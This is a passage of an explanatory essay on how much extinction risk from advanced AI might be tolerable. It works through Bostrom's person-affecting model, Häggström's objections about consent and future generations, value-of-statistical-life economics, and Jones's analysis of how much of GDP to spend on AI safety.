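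|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

The values of 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because safety progress slows sharply at those points.

Lower mortality makes waiting less harmful, so the planner waits for a safer AI. Higher mortality has the opposite effect. Discounting weakens both effects because it reduces the value of a postponed benefit even when nobody is dying. At a 3% discount rate, mortality and discounting together reduce that value by 5.5% a year. Cutting mortality to 1 in 1,400 a year lowers this rate to 3.1%. At a 1.5% discount rate, the same cut in mortality lowers it from 4.0% to 1.6%, a much larger proportional fall.

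Even doubling mortality changes most of these delays only modestly. Doubling it adds 2.5 percentage points a year, nearly 14 times the highest background hazard, so a realistic extinction hazard would hardly change them.

Bostrom thinks if mortality changed suddenly around the arrival of advanced AI, it would probably rise. New weapons or a major war could kill many people quickly, while medical advances must go through trials and then reach billions of patients. But if people became confident of an effective treatment for ageing, they might reasonably wait decades for safer AI.

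Such a treatment would also make the other extinction risks matter more to them. If medicine had already raised life expectancy to 1,400 years without AI, ending an extinction risk of one in six per century would justify a 72% risk of extinction from AI, compared with 6.8% today. A long-lived population that cared only about itself would have almost as much reason to fear extinction as a planner who cared about future generations.

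### Should only existing people count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out most of what people care about. The model gives no weight to his concern for future generations. It measures how long and how well people live but largely ignores their other preferences. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

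He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. A higher life expectancy would show that the gamble benefits people on average, but not that anyone has the right to take it on their behalf.

Readers who discussed the paper online raised similar objections, and some pointed out that people want their children to have good lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom argues in the paper that concerns for relatives may roughly cancel out, since an old person might favour delay for the sake of a grandchild, while the grandchild might favour speed for the sake of a grandparent. This does not answer the objection about people not yet born, who have no reason to want AI sooner that could offset the reasons for caution.

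One reader described a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. In Bostrom's first model, this deal has the same value as a gamble with a 97% risk of extinction. Most people would find the deal horrifying, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that his first model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, given his assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. For example, the model leaves out the possibility that extra years lose value, which his later models include. He also saw moral differences between deliberately killing part of the population and allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected outcomes were the same.

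On the broader objection, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of what matters, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and so worth studying separately. Häggström anticipates this defence and considers it evasive, because a reader could take the paper as support for rushing ahead while its author disclaims any recommendation. The paper does state that its analysis supports no particular policy by itself, but that qualification is harder to remember than its summary of the practical lesson, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

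How much concern for the future would it take to change the answer? Suppose each living person values humanity's continued existence as much as W extra years of their own life, and AI does not affect humanity's later prospects. The cutoff for a gain from 40 to 1,400 years is then

1,360 / (1,400 + W).

If W is 40, so that people care as much about humanity's future as about the rest of their own lives, the cutoff is still 94%. To reject a 10% risk, they would need a W of at least 12,200 years. But this result depends heavily on how much AI extends life and how much people discount the future. If AI extended remaining life to only 60 years, a W of 140 would be enough to reject the same risk. If it extended remaining life to 1,400 years and people discounted the future at 3%, they would need to value humanity's future about six times as much as their own remaining lives.

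If people can delay AI, even a small sacrifice for future generations could make it much safer. Suppose the AI risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year. Without discounting, life expectancy is highest with a delay of 9.5 years, which lowers the risk to 19.4%. If people gave up a tenth of that life expectancy, they could wait about 20 years and launch at a risk of about 7%.

Another difficulty is how people value very long lives. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a gamble with even odds of doubling their remaining lifespan or dying at once. He uses research on how people value additional years of life to get a middle estimate of how quickly that value declines. Under this estimate, people would reject a 50% risk of death but still accept one of up to 40%. Someone deciding whether to gamble with everyone's survival may have other reasons to refuse.

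### How economists value one risk among many

Economists faced a related problem when deciding how much people should pay to reduce one cause of death when others remain. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death divided by the size of that reduction. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-1,000 risk, the value is $10 million.

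*Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) finds that other mortality risks reduce the value of a statistical life under reasonable assumptions about how people regard money for themselves and their heirs. Large risks can reduce it substantially, while small ones have a negligible effect. This raises the tolerable risk from AI, because people would give up less to avoid it.

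John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser identified the "dead-anyway" effect, which works in the opposite direction. A person who faces a high risk of death is less likely to need money later, so spending it on safety is less of a sacrifice. They are therefore willing to pay more for a given reduction in the risk, which lowers the risk they will tolerate.

A simple one-year calculation shows how both results can be true. Let p be the risk that a person can pay to reduce and b an independent background risk. Let D be the difference in utility between living and dying, u′ the value of another dollar to the person if they live, and v′ its value to their heirs if they die. The amount they would pay per unit of risk reduction is

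D / [(1 − p)(u′ − v′) + v′/(1 − b)].

If money is worth more to a person while alive than to their heirs, a higher p raises this amount and a higher b lowers it. If the money is worth nothing to heirs, a p of 10% raises the amount by 11% compared with a tiny p. If a dollar is worth half as much to heirs as to the person, a b of 0.182% lowers it by only 0.09%.

If b is the risk of human extinction, even that small reduction disappears, because nobody would survive to inherit the money. The background risk then reduces the value of staying safe and the value of keeping the money by the same proportion, as in Jones's static model.

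Over many years, however, a continuing hazard also shortens the life that people are trying to protect. For someone with 40 years left, a one-in-six risk per century reduces the value of that life by 6.8% without discounting, or by 3.2% with a 3% discount rate. This again slightly raises tolerance for AI risk. Conversely, reducing one cause of death makes it more worthwhile to reduce the others.

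Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck studied the same kind of interaction between catastrophes in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). They showed that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe that would be worth averting on its own. The benefits of averting several add up, but the costs compound because paying for each project makes people poorer and the next one harder to afford.

For example, suppose that γ = 2 and society would give up a third of its consumption to avert either one of two catastrophes. If averting each one costs two-sevenths of consumption (28.6%), averting just one leaves society as well off as a 7% rise in consumption would. Averting both would cost 49% of consumption for a benefit worth 50%, which is equivalent to a rise of only 2%, so society should avert just one.

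Their result implies that other dangers can raise or lower tolerance for AI risk. A country that has already spent heavily to prevent pandemics has less left to spend on avoiding AI risk, which raises its tolerance. But if other catastrophes would destroy consumption without killing people, and γ is above 1, averting each catastrophe becomes more valuable, because people would expect to be poorer and additional losses would hurt them more. This lowers tolerance. A background risk of extinction raises it, because it reduces the number of years in which people could suffer those losses.

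### Paying to make AI safer

Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending assumes that AI is coming, and its main calculation also counts only the value of present lives. The case for spending is that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person.

In his baseline, people spend a share s of GDP on safety every year for ten years and then face a single AI risk of 1%. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With his discount rate of about 1% a year and γ = 2, the best share satisfies

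e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)².

The 4.23 means the first dollar spent produces benefits worth $4.23. Each further dollar produces less benefit and is harder for people to give up as their consumption falls, so they should stop at 15.8% of GDP.

Jones does not calculate how much other existential risks would change this share. A background hazard reduces both the chance that people survive the ten years of spending and how long they can expect to live afterwards. Jones values the 30 years remaining after that decade at three-quarters of the original $10 million. With a background risk of one in six per century, the two effects lower 4.23 to 4.04 and the best share of GDP to 15.3%. With Ord's non-AI estimates, the best share is 15.6%.

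Other uncertainties matter far more. Halving the assumed AI risk to 0.5% reduces the best share of GDP to spend to 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9%. When Jones varies his assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best share averages 8.1%, but in a third of them it is zero.

In his baseline, the background hazard alone would reduce the best spending to zero only if it reached about 6.4% a year, 35 times the highest reference value. Otherwise, the hazard could determine whether any spending is worthwhile only if the AI risk were already close to the threshold, which is 0.236% with no background hazard and 0.247% with a hazard of one in six per century.
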